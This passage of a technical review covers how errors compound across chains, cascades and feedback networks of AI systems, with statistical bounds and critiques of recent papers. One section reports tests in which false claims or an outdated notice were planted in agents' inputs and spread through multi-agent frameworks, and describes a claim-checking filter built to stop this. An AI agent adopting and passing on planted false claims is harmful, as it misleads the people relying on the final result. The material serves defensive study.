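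Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a system that has nobody to ask for help. In each round it either acts, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount, or abstains, which yields 0. Their algorithm acts only when an input is close enough to familiar ones and its experience doesn't show that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average shortfall per round approaches zero. If every input is extremely unfamiliar, no method can achieve this, because the system can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a huge loss. The result also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which is more plausible for an invoice that can wait than for a car on a motorway.

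### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, but the article does not specifically require a fallback. Technical redundancy is one way to achieve robustness under the article, and it "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article sets no maximum error rate.

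The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An ordinary invoice reader is probably not high-risk under the Act, and cars mostly follow separate approval rules.

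## Errors passed along a chain of AI systems

The document reader passes its output to the approval model, and a bookkeeping model might then assign the payment to an account. Each system in this chain takes the previous one's output as its input. The company wants an error limit for the final result, but it can't work one out from the separate systems' limits alone.

### Adding and multiplying error rates

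Suppose three systems are each right on 90% of documents and err independently. All three are then right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of documents. With six systems the figure falls to 53%, so a company could buy six components that each meet a 90% accuracy guarantee and still have a chain that fails on almost half of its documents.

Systems in a chain rarely err independently, though. The union bound avoids that assumption:

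share of documents with an error somewhere ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K

Here e₁ to e_K are the error rates of the K systems. The sum counts a document once for every system that errs on it, so it can be too high but never too low. If three systems each err on 10% of documents, at most 30% of documents are affected, and at least 70% get through without an error. Exactly 70% get through if the systems err on entirely different documents, so the 72.9% expected from independent errors isn't a safe minimum. If all three err on the same documents, 90% get through.

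To guarantee 90% for the whole chain, the company can divide the permitted 10% error equally among the three systems, so that each may miss 3.3% of the time. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. With split conformal prediction, each system then needs at least 29 calibration documents instead of 9, and its sets of answers are usually larger.

For two systems, the exact figure depends on their error correlation ρ, the degree to which they err on the same inputs. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, writes the share of cases with an error somewhere as

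e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂ − ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two systems in a chain each err 10% of the time, the probability that at least one errs is 19% when their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 16.3% when ρ = 0.3, and 10% when they always err together.

With three or more systems, the overlaps between pairs no longer determine how often at least one system fails. Li gives two cases in which each of three systems fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. At least one system fails 73% of the time in one case and 96% in the other. Subtracting every pair's overlap from the union bound can also give a result that is far too low. If three systems all fail on the same 10% of documents, the union bound is 30%, and subtracting three overlaps of 10% leaves zero. Li proves that the bound stays valid if one subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the systems without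 a loop. For three systems that means two overlaps, which gives the correct 10% in this example.

### How one error changes the next system's input

So far, a document has counted as a failure if any system erred on it. The company cares more about whether the final decision is right, and that depends on how the approval model handles misreadings:

final error = (1 − e) × a + e × b

Here e is the reader's error rate, a is the approval model's error rate on correct readings, and b is its error rate on misreadings. When the reader answers everything, e is 1.98%. Suppose a is 2% and b is 60%. Out of 10,000 documents, the 9,802 correct readings lead to 196 wrong decisions and the 198 misreadings lead to 119, for a total of 315, or 3.1%. The approval model decides correctly on the other 79 misreadings, perhaps because the reader got only a delivery date wrong or the amount didn't match the order.

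A company that tested the approval model only on correct readings would see an error rate of 2%. Multiplying the two success rates gives an error rate of 1 − 0.9802 × 0.98 = 3.9%, which is too high because it counts every misreading as a wrong decision. Neither calculation includes b, the approval model's error rate on misread documents, which largely determines how much outliers raise the chain's error rate. If outliers rise from 2% to 5% of documents, the reader's error rate rises to 3.45% and the chain's to 4.0%. Every 100 additional misreadings add 58 wrong decisions.

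The ability to recover matters even more in long chains. Suppose ten systems in a row each err on 2% of correct inputs. If no system recovers from a wrong input, 18.3% of the final outputs are wrong. If each system recovers from 40% of its wrong inputs, the error rate never exceeds 4.8%, however long the chain.

But to recover from a misread total, the approval model needs more than the typed number, such as the scan or the purchase order.

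### Measuring how errors spread

Misreadings are rare, so b is harder to measure than a. The company would have to process about 50,000 documents to collect 1,000 natural misreadings. It could instead take 1,000 correct records, insert typical misreadings, and count the wrong decisions, which would give b to within about 3 percentage points.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, intercept the messages between the modules of a simulated self-driving car. They add noise to camera images or delete points from the laser scan, choosing when and with what probability. The chain runs from the sensors to object detection and then to localisation, which works out where each object is on the road.

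Pan and colleagues distinguish primary errors, which a module makes by itself, from propagated errors, which a faulty input triggers. A log of detection errors does not record which kind each one is, so their model treats a module's error rate at any moment as the sum of its own rate and an additional rate due to earlier upstream errors. To fit the model, they alternate between estimating how likely each error is to be propagated and updating the rates.

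Engineers can use this distinction to decide what to fix. If a detector makes five errors an hour and three of them come from blurred images, a better detection algorithm that is equally sensitive to blur would remove at most two. However, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the injected errors, and engineers can't inject kinds of outliers that no one has thought of.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often each model in chains of three language models corrected a wrong answer and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers it after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. Every model also sees the original question, so later models can in principle correct earlier errors.

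The published repair and harm rates are shares of all cases, and they convert to whole numbers of cases only on AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions. Combining the AGIEval rates with the planners' error rates gives a rough estimate of how executors handled wrong answers, assuming each planner erred equally often in every chain.

| Executor | Wrong answers received (estimate) | Repaired | Right answers spoiled |
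|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 161 | 79 (49%) | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 10 (14%) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 142 | 12 (8%) | 7 |

How often a system recovers from errors depends a lot on which system made them. Most of the wrong answers that Claude received came from GPT-4o, which was by far the worst planner on this test, with an error rate of 40%. Gemini received far fewer wrong answers, and about half of those came from another copy of Gemini. Barrak's conclusion that Gemini is a weak corrector therefore doesn't follow.

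Barrak also reports that a structured handoff, in which each model passes on its answer in a checked and consistent format, raised the accuracy of a chain of three Claude models from 61.42% to 97.64% on programming questions. But Claude, as the planner, was already right on 96% of these questions before any handoff, compared with 53.54% on its own in a separate baseline test. Most of the improvement was therefore present at the first stage, and a difference in prompts or in the required answer format probably explains more of it than the handoff does. On logic questions, the structured format changed accuracy by less than 4 points in either direction. The models are now old, and the paper is inconsistent about which version of Claude was used.

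### Outliers and refusals further down the chain

When the reading model misclassifies a court summons as a reminder, it produces an ordinary-looking record: reminder, 480 euros, due in 14 days. The approval model has processed thousands of such records. Suppose a detector has already examined the scans and missed 40 of 200 outliers. A second detector that examined the same scans and independently missed 20% of outliers would leave only 8 undetected. If the second detector examines the records instead, and those of the 40 missed outliers look like any others, it flags them no more often than ordinary records. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it catches 2 of the 40.

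Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. They point out that the format one system uses to pass results to the next usually includes the decision but not how uncertain it was. If the system reading a document gives "invoice" a probability of 0.51 and "credit note" 0.49, it outputs "invoice", just as it would at 0.99. The next system then tends to treat the answer as reliable because it is complete and in the right format.

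Language models drop expressions of doubt even when they communicate in ordinary sentences. *Lost Before Translation* describes five studies in which AI systems passed texts along a chain, as in the game of telephone. Hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared, and texts that started very certain or very doubtful converged on moderate confidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that a model may invent details that an ambiguous message leaves out.

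Measuring the last model's uncertainty doesn't recover the uncertainty lost earlier in the chain. *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 paper, applied four standard measures of uncertainty to a language model that answered and a second that relayed the reply, using three different models. The two models' uncertainties correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. This makes sense because a model can have low uncertainty about copying "480 euros" correctly and no information about whether 480 was right.

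The obvious remedy is for each model to pass on its uncertainty with its answer. Shi and colleagues found that an uncertainty signal reduced the next model's overconfidence for every model they tested. *DebUnc*, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, applies this to models that debate a question, either by stating each model's confidence in the prompt or by adjusting the other models' attention to its words. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) emphasises that the signal has to keep its meaning as it is passed along. For example, a later model should not treat a confidence of 0.97 that a document is an invoice as confidence that the total is right.

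Shi and colleagues consider a single number insufficient because it doesn't show why the first model was unsure, so it can't be used to decide whether to rescan the page or ask a person. They propose passing on part of the model's internal representation as well. That could work between two compatible language models, but not with payment software that accepts only typed fields. It also wouldn't help when the first model is confidently wrong, as when it gives the summons a 0.97 probability of being a reminder.

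The reader could also pass on a whole conformal set. If the set contains "invoice" and "credit note", the approval model processes the record once as each type, and the chain keeps every decision that either run allows. When the reader's set covers the true type, one of the runs uses the correct type, so the approval model's limit only has to hold for correct readings. If each system has a miss rate of 10%, the union bound gives at least 80% coverage for the combined set of decisions. But the number of results can multiply with each system, so three systems that each allow two answers per input can produce up to eight results, and a person has to choose among them.

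A refusal can also cause errors downstream. If the approval model was trained only on complete records, a blank amount is an outlier to it, and some software would silently turn the blank into zero. The reader that declines 650 of 10,000 documents makes 113 errors on the rest, and its answers lead to about 253 wrong decisions. If the approval model errs on half of the 650 blank records, that adds 325, and the chain's error rate is 5.8%. The rate was 3.1% without refusals, so refusals improved the reader but made the chain worse. If clerks fill in the blanks with a 5% error rate, the chain's error rate is 2.8%.

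### Matching the conditions of each limit

The error limit for each system in a chain should specify the inputs it covers, and the preceding system should come with a guarantee that its outputs are of that kind. For example, an approval model might have a limit of 2% errors on records whose type and total are correct. The system that produces the records then needs a guarantee of how often both are correct.

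Let ε_k be the largest probability that system k fails when all the earlier ones have succeeded. Then:

probability that every system succeeds ≥ (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − ε_K)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and doesn't require independence. For the reader and the approval model, it gives 0.9802 × 0.98 = 96.1%, so at most 3.9% of final decisions are wrong. The earlier multiplication could overstate the error rate but not understate it, because the approval model's 2% limit applied to correctly read documents. Li proves the general result and notes that ordinary conformal calibration doesn't supply these conditional limits, because its misses may be concentrated among the documents that the earlier systems handled correctly.

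The next system's type of error limit affects what the previous system has to guarantee. If the limit covers every input in a stated set, the previous system only has to keep its outputs inside that set. For example, the verified obstacle detector guaranteed detection up to a certain distance, and the car drove slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the limit holds only on average, the previous system also has to preserve the mix of inputs that the average is based on.

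For example, suppose the approval model errs on 1% of small invoices and 11% of large ones. If nine in ten invoices are small, its average error rate is 2%. Then the invoice reader begins declining half of the small invoices, perhaps because many are crumpled till receipts. Everything it passes on is still correct, but the approval model's average error rate rises to 2.8%.

Some conditions are easy to check during operation, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Others, such as whether the total is correct, are hard to check, so the company has to estimate from labelled samples how often they hold. When the systems belong to different companies, those companies have to include the conditions in an agreement. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that interactions between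 organisations' AI agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Matching conditions between systems can't protect the start of the chain. The reader's error limit holds for four types of document, but no earlier system ensures that only those types arrive. The first summons, which is not one of the four, enters at the reader, and every later guarantee depends on the reader or its detector stopping it.

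### Calibrating the highest score

If the company can calibrate the chain as a whole, it can avoid combining separate limits. *PASC* (Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal), a preprint by Kotte (2026), does this with a single threshold. With 99 calibration documents, three systems and a 90% target, the method works as follows.

1. Run every calibration document through the whole chain, and score each system as in split conformal prediction.
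2. Keep only the highest of the three scores for each document. If the reader's score is 0.05, the approval model's 0.30 and the bookkeeping model's 0.12, keep 0.30.
3. Take the 90th smallest of these 99 scores as the threshold for all three systems' answer sets.

All three sets contain the right answer exactly when the highest of the three scores is at or below the threshold. If the calibration documents and the new document are exchangeable, so are their highest scores. The usual argument about ranks then applies to these scores, so the probability that all three sets contain the right answer is at least 90%. This holds even if the systems' errors are correlated. Because step 1 runs the whole chain, the approval model's scores include the effect of the reader's mistakes.

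The shared threshold works best if the systems' scores are on similar scales. If the bookkeeping model often gives the right answer a score of 0.8 while the reader rarely gives it more than 0.1, the threshold will be near 0.8, and the reader's sets will include every type with a probability of at least 0.2.

Kotte tested PASC on a chain that finds names in news articles, links each name to an encyclopaedia entry, and assigns it one of 18 types such as person or organisation. These are the shares of 500 test texts on which all three stages counted as covered, averaged over five resamplings, with a 90% target:

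| Method | All texts | Hardest fifth of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration at 90% each | 86.5% | 30% |
| Union bound with equal shares | 93.4% | 67% |
| PASC | 96.4% | 82% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The proof needs scores based on the true answers, but the paper defines its experiment's scores using the models' predicted answers. A confident mistake then gets a low score and counts as covered, as the summons would if a model labelled it "reminder" with 0.97 confidence. So the 96.4% may be the share of texts on which the models were confident enough, rather than the share they got right.

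The calibration and test texts also seem to have differed. The first stage alone, calibrated for 90%, covered 86.0% of the test texts, but 90.2% after Kotte mixed the two collections and split them at random. Most of the shortfall under separate calibration was therefore already present at the first stage. The difference between the collections may also explain why a version of the union bound with unequal shares, which should guarantee 90%, reached only 83.4%. PASC also fell short of an 80% target, reaching 76.6%.

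On Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, every text counted as covered under PASC, while coverage under separate calibration fell to 65% and 59%, respectively. Kotte acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover such a shift in the data and attributes PASC's result to the larger threshold. In a six-stage test, with some artificial stages, PASC stayed near its target. Separate calibration fell to about 53%, which is what multiplying the stages' coverage rates gives if their errors are independent. The mathematics of PASC is sound and simple, but the method still needs testing with true labels on a real chain.

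### Risk budgets for model cascades

Error rates add up exactly in a cascade, where a small model answers if it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the question to a larger one. At most one model's answer is accepted for each question, so no error is counted twice. A cascade isn't a chain in the sense used so far, because later models answer the original question and don't process earlier outputs.

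Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this to give each model a share of the permitted error. If a model answers 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate among its own answers is 20%, but it uses up only 2 percentage points of the total. Each stage then has to pass a test on labelled cases that played no part in setting up the cascade. With m wrongly accepted answers in n cases, it passes if

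(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the permitted error

If the company divides its 1.5% error limit equally among three models, each model needs at least 199 test documents, and a model tested on exactly 199 passes only if it makes no errors. The company uses the cascade only if every model passes. The proof adds one imaginary error to each test, much like the worst-case loss in conformal risk control, and it holds even when the models' errors are correlated.

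Sun and colleagues report their main results at an error limit of 45%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smallest of their three models got 25.3% of questions wrong when it answered all of them, so a cascade could meet that limit by accepting every answer from this model. Their method accepted wrong answers on 16.7% of the 300 test questions, compared with 18.0% for a method that tests only the total, a difference of four answers.

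The limit also leaves out some errors. If no model is confident enough, the system returns the most confident answer anyway, and a mistake in that answer isn't counted as an error. In one variant, 13.3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the measured risk was 9.3%. A company that wants to limit errors across all the answers its customers receive has to count the other 4% too.

### Auditing systems that can't be recalibrated

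PASC needs every system's scores on the same documents. If the reader and the approval model come from different suppliers, the company may have only logs of which documents each one got wrong, and it can use Li's method instead. The company runs a sample of documents through the finished chain, finds the right answers for both stages, and counts the failures. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for each system's error rate and a lower confidence limit for the rate at which both fail on the same document, and subtracts the lower limit from the sum of the upper limits. With only two systems, it can also count the documents on which either one failed and calculate a single upper limit from that count, which is usually tighter.

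Finding a document on which both systems fail can take a large sample. If the two systems fail together on 1% of documents, the company has to audit about 300 documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Li proves that no valid method can do substantially better.

Li tested this on a chain that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant, using six language models and two datasets. The average error correlation was 0.30. An earlier way of defining the labels had pushed it close to 1, because the first answer determined which second answers were possible, so an error at the first stage forced one at the second. With a large enough audit, the single count gave a limit 13.7% tighter than the union bound with equal shares. Combining separate limits for the error rates and the overlap tightened the limit by only 0.6% on average. When the audit was too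 small, the limit was worse than the union bound. Li did not test chains with more than two stages.

On familiar data, the chain covered both right answers in 92.7% of cases on average, above the 90% target. Li then tested a single stage by applying classifiers calibrated on one dataset to traffic from the other. In all 12 combinations, the answer sets missed the right answer every time, even where the classifier's top answer was right in up to 78% of cases. The classifiers had become so unsure that usually no answer met the threshold, leaving 96% to 100% of the sets empty. An operator would notice this at once, provided the next system stops when it receives an empty set.

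## Errors in networks of AI systems with feedback

Unlike in a chain, an error in a feedback loop comes back to a system that has already handled it, and it may be larger or smaller by then. The document company creates such a loop if it retrains the reader every month on the readings that the approval model accepted. An accepted misreading becomes a wrong training label, and the retrained reader misreads more documents of the same kind.

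### The small-gain condition

A system's gain is the size of its output error divided by the size of its input error. In this loop, error size is the number of misread documents. Suppose the approval model lets 80 of every 100 misreadings into the training data, and 100 wrong labels cause the retrained reader to misread 50 more documents the next month. The gains are 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.4, is the share of an error that remains after one trip around the loop.

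If a dirty scanner causes 100 misreadings in one month and the company then cleans it, the loop produces another 40 in the second month, 16 in the third and about 6 in the fourth, so the error dies out. If nobody cleans the scanner, it causes 100 new misreadings every month on top of those from the loop. The monthly total rises from 100 to 140 and then 156, and levels off at 167, so the loop multiplies the scanner's own errors by 1.67.

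In general, let e be the outside error, and let g₁ and g₂ be the highest gains that the two systems can have. The total error x is at most the outside error plus whatever comes back around the loop:

x ≤ e + g₁g₂x, which gives x ≤ e / (1 − g₁g₂)

The second inequality follows only if g₁g₂ is below 1, which control engineers call the small-gain condition. The bound holds regardless of how the two systems work internally.

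The bound gets much weaker as the product of the gains approaches 1. At 0.9, the loop multiplies an outside error by 10, so the scanner's 100 misreadings a month eventually become 1,000. After six months the monthly total is only 469, so a six-month trial would miss more than half of the eventual error. Small mistakes in measuring the gains also matter, because a product of 0.85 gives a multiplier of 6.7 and a product of 0.95 gives 20. At 1, the monthly total rises by 100 every month without limit. Above 1, even a one-time error keeps growing.

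Errors in a loop can stay bounded even when g₁g₂ is not below 1, because g₁ and g₂ are worst-case gains and the two systems may not reach them on the same errors. But the bound is valid only if no error has a higher gain than g₁ in the first system or g₂ in the second, and outliers can have higher gains. For example, the approval model might catch some misread invoices because their amounts don't match an order, but accept every court summons that the reading model has labelled as a reminder. If each wrong label then leads the retrained reading model to mislabel an average of 1.2 more summonses, the product for summonses is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1.

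Such an error can be too rare to notice at first. If 99 of the 100 new misreadings each month are ordinary, with a product of 0.4, and one is of a summons, the average product is about 0.41 and the loop seems safe. After two years, the ordinary misreadings have levelled off at 165 a month, while the misread summonses have reached 392 a month and are still growing, provided enough summonses arrive. The company would have to measure the gain for each kind of error separately, which it can't do for kinds it has never seen.

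With more than two systems, engineers can put all the gains in a matrix. The condition is then that the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the errors eventually grow or shrink each time every system passes on what it received.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Many AI systems exchange text, and a false statement in a text has no obvious size. An AI agent, meaning a language model that exchanges messages and uses tools to complete a task, either relies on the statement or doesn't. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, therefore adapt a model of how diseases spread. Suppose the company has five agents, and one of them concludes from a smudged invoice that a certain supplier bills in dollars. The model uses these quantities:

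- sᵢ is the probability that agent i relies on the false claim in the current round.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 otherwise. These values form the connection matrix A.
- β is the adoption probability, the chance that reading one agent that relies on the claim makes the reader rely on it too.
- δ is the recovery rate, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round.

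Agent j fails to pass the claim to agent i with probability 1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ. If the agents' influences are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms. Agent i can rely on the claim in the next round because it did so before and hasn't recovered, or because it has newly adopted it:

next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product of (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ) over all j]

While the claim is still rare, all the sᵢ are small. The factor 1 − sᵢ is then close to 1, and the expression in square brackets is close to β times the sum of aᵢⱼsⱼ. This leaves

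next s ≈ (1 − δ)s + βAs

where s is the list of all the probabilities. If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A, the claim eventually grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ in each round. It therefore spreads if βρ is greater than δ.

If all five agents read each other, each reads four others and ρ is 4. With an adoption probability of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.3, the growth factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, or growth of 10% a round. If the agents form a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, ρ is 2 and the factor is 0.9, so the claim declines by 10% a round. Following a single agent that starts with the claim gives the same factors. After one round, that agent still relies on the claim with probability 0.7, and each of its readers has adopted it with probability 0.1. The expected number of agents with the claim is therefore 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.1 in the fully connected network and 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 =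 0.9 in the ring.

The growth factor describes how the spread starts, not how far it goes. In the fully connected example, the full equation levels off when about 22% of agents rely on the claim, which is barely more than one of the five agents. A network of a thousand agents that each read four others would also level off at about 22%, but the claim would have spread from one agent to more than 200.

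The criterion can also give the wrong answer, as it does for a one-way chain. An error can travel the chain's whole length, but the largest eigenvalue is zero because no agent receives output from a later one, so by the criterion the claim should decline from the start. With an adoption probability of 0.9 and a recovery rate of 0.05, the expected number of agents with the claim instead rises from 1 to 1.85 in the first round. The eigenvalue describes what happens after many rounds, and by then a chain of five agents has no new agents left to adopt the claim.

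### How well the model fits real agents

Xie and colleagues tested the model on networks of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each type of network. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it. The eigenvalues and growth factors below follow from the networks' connections and the fitted values.

| Network | Adoption probability | Recovery rate | Largest eigenvalue | Growth factor | Agents with the codeword at the end |
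|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub connected to four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 2.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 | 92% |
| All read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 2.46 | 98% |

The codeword reached almost every agent in the chain, although the growth factor is below 1.

The fitted curves follow the observed spread closely, but this is fairly weak evidence because each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points. The adoption probability is also supposed to describe only the agents, while the matrix describes their connections. Yet it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92, perhaps because each message has less influence when an agent reads four at once. The company therefore couldn't measure the probability in a chain and use it to predict what would happen if all the agents read each other.

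The recovery rates are close to zero, perhaps partly because agents have no grounds for objecting to a meaningless codeword. But fits to runs in which a simulated attacker planted actual false claims also gave recovery rates of only 0 to 0.10. If these values are typical, agents rarely drop a false claim once they rely on it, and almost any loop between them will let it spread.

Xie and colleagues also tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents. They placed an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In AutoGen, CAMEL, CrewAI, LangGraph and MetaGPT, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In LangChain, an average of 89% did. Each team had only three or four agents, but these included reviewers, whose job was to find mistakes.

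This setup probably helped the notice spread, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, the claim hardly ever reached the final result in most settings.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. CrewAI and LangGraph both have a hub, an agent that gives tasks to the others and collects their answers. An error that started at the hub reached 100% of agents in both frameworks. An error that started with one of the other agents reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the hub adopted it.

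The paper argues that a false claim also becomes harder to correct over time, because later work builds on it. That is plausible, but the published measurement doesn't test it. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and corrections at step 6 came after an average of 3.9. These averages count the contaminated rounds before the correction, so they would rise with delay even if the claim were equally easy to correct at every step.

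### Tracing and blocking claims

To stop false claims, Xie and colleagues add a program that checks every message on its way from one agent to another.

1. Split the message into single claims, such as "this supplier bills in dollars".
2. Compare each claim with a record of confirmed claims. Let the claim through if it follows from the record, and return the message to its sender if a claim contradicts the record.
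3. If the record doesn't settle the matter, either check the claim against outside evidence or pass it on with a warning, depending on the mode.
4. Add the claim to the record together with its source, so that an auditor can trace where it came from.

The fastest mode never checks unsettled claims, the balanced mode checks only those from hubs and similar agents, and the strict mode checks all of them. In tests with a planted false claim, the final result was free of it in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs, respectively, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. These are averages over three frameworks and three ways of wording the claim. In one of the nine combinations, which used LangGraph, the fastest mode kept the result clean in only 58% of runs. The strict mode used about 58,000 tokens for each usable, clean result, and the fastest mode used about 21,000.

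Blocking contradicted claims was essential. When the checks stayed in place but let these claims through, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% without any protection. A warning in a message evidently had little effect on the agents that read it.

Even with the program, the fitted growth factors stay above 1. The fastest mode reduced growth from 65% to 12% a round in LangGraph, and from 68% to 15% in AutoGen. Few agents held the false claim at the end of these runs, but at 12% growth a round, their number would double about every six rounds. The program may therefore only slow the claim's spread, which is enough for a short task but perhaps not for agents that work together for weeks. The fits are uncertain because recovery is hard to estimate when few agents adopt the claim.

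The program also depends on what it can look up. The researchers had themselves built the knowledge base for the checks. The company could refute the claim about dollars with the supplier's contract, but for a new supplier it may have nothing to compare the claim with.

### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each agent responds to errors and uses the results to predict the effect on the whole network. Its method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs the same question twice, once normally and once with an added error. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output change between runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the sources and irrelevance.

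REPA uses these scores to estimate how changes in earlier messages affect an agent's input, and how changes in that input affect the agent's output. Each estimate is a matrix of gains, because one kind of error can lead to another. REPA multiplies the gains along each path from the added error to the final answer, then adds the results.

As a simplified example with one kind of error, suppose two agents report to a third, which writes the final answer. One passes on 50% of an error, the other passes on 80%, and the third agent passes on 40% of what it receives from each. If both reporting agents receive the error, 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of it reaches the answer. If only the agent that passes on 50% receives it, 20% reaches the answer.

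REPA counts each use of an agent as a separate step, so loops don't need special treatment. Two agents that exchange drafts for three rounds become a chain of six steps. The sum then has a finite number of terms, so the predicted error is finite even if the small-gain condition fails. With a loop product of 1.2, three rounds multiply a constant outside error by 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 = 3.64. Twenty rounds would multiply it by 187, so limiting the number of rounds is useful only if the limit is low.

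Yu and colleagues added errors to six types of network built from three language models of different sizes. The networks answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When all the agents that read the shared input received the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 points. Agents with correct information can still overrule a single agent that received the error, but when the error is in the shared input, they have no correct version to compare it with.

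The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy in every network without added errors, but its networks still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when the error was in the shared input. The size of the loss also depended on the type of network. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a network where all agents were connected, but only from 34% to 28% in one that sent feedback for a fixed number of rounds.

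REPA was good at predicting which conditions would let errors spread most. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread, which is 1 when both give the same order, was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models. A regression from the added error to the final answer, without the steps between, reached only 0.36 to 0.58.

REPA was much less accurate at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than direct regression, which was off by 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. Yu and colleagues also point out that their scores measure how much a text changes, not the probability of a wrong answer. The company could use REPA to choose between two networks, but not to state an error limit for either.

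Such measurements could also be used to decide where to intervene. In one test, researchers disabled the functions of selected agents and let each repair method restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Restoring the agent that REPA picked raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of the undamaged networks.

### What the amplification factors measure

Connecting agents can also reduce errors, if they correct each other more often than they mislead each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Two widely quoted figures from this work seem to mean that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents under a central hub only 4.4 times.

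A revised version of the paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, team and task, distinguishes two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by that of a single agent, and Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor uses the amount of text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation comes from coordination failures. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed on 53% of tasks, and multiplying that by either figure gives more than 100%.

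The failure ratios in this table follow from the average success rates in the paper.

| Team | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central hub | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Central hub plus direct messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

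These ratios are a little lower than the range of 1.1 to 1.3, possibly because the researchers averaged over the tasks differently. By either calculation, teams failed at most moderately more often than a single agent.

The paper sometimes attributes the 17.2 to errors spreading unchecked. This is misleading because the independent agents never exchange messages, and a program only joins their answers. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, the trace-level factor had no significant overall effect on performance.

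### When connection reduces errors

Teams with a hub that checked answers, or in which agents debated, made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Despite making fewer factual errors, the teams with a hub or debate solved about as many tasks as a single agent. Coordination took up part of a fixed budget for reasoning, and the messages between agents caused misunderstandings, conflicting assignments and other problems. Kim and colleagues found such problems in 1.8% of cases with a central hub and 12.4% when the agents could also write to each other directly.

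The effect of a hub varied greatly with the task. In financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a hub raised the share of solved tasks from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where every step depended on the one before, it lowered the share from 56.8% to 28.2%.

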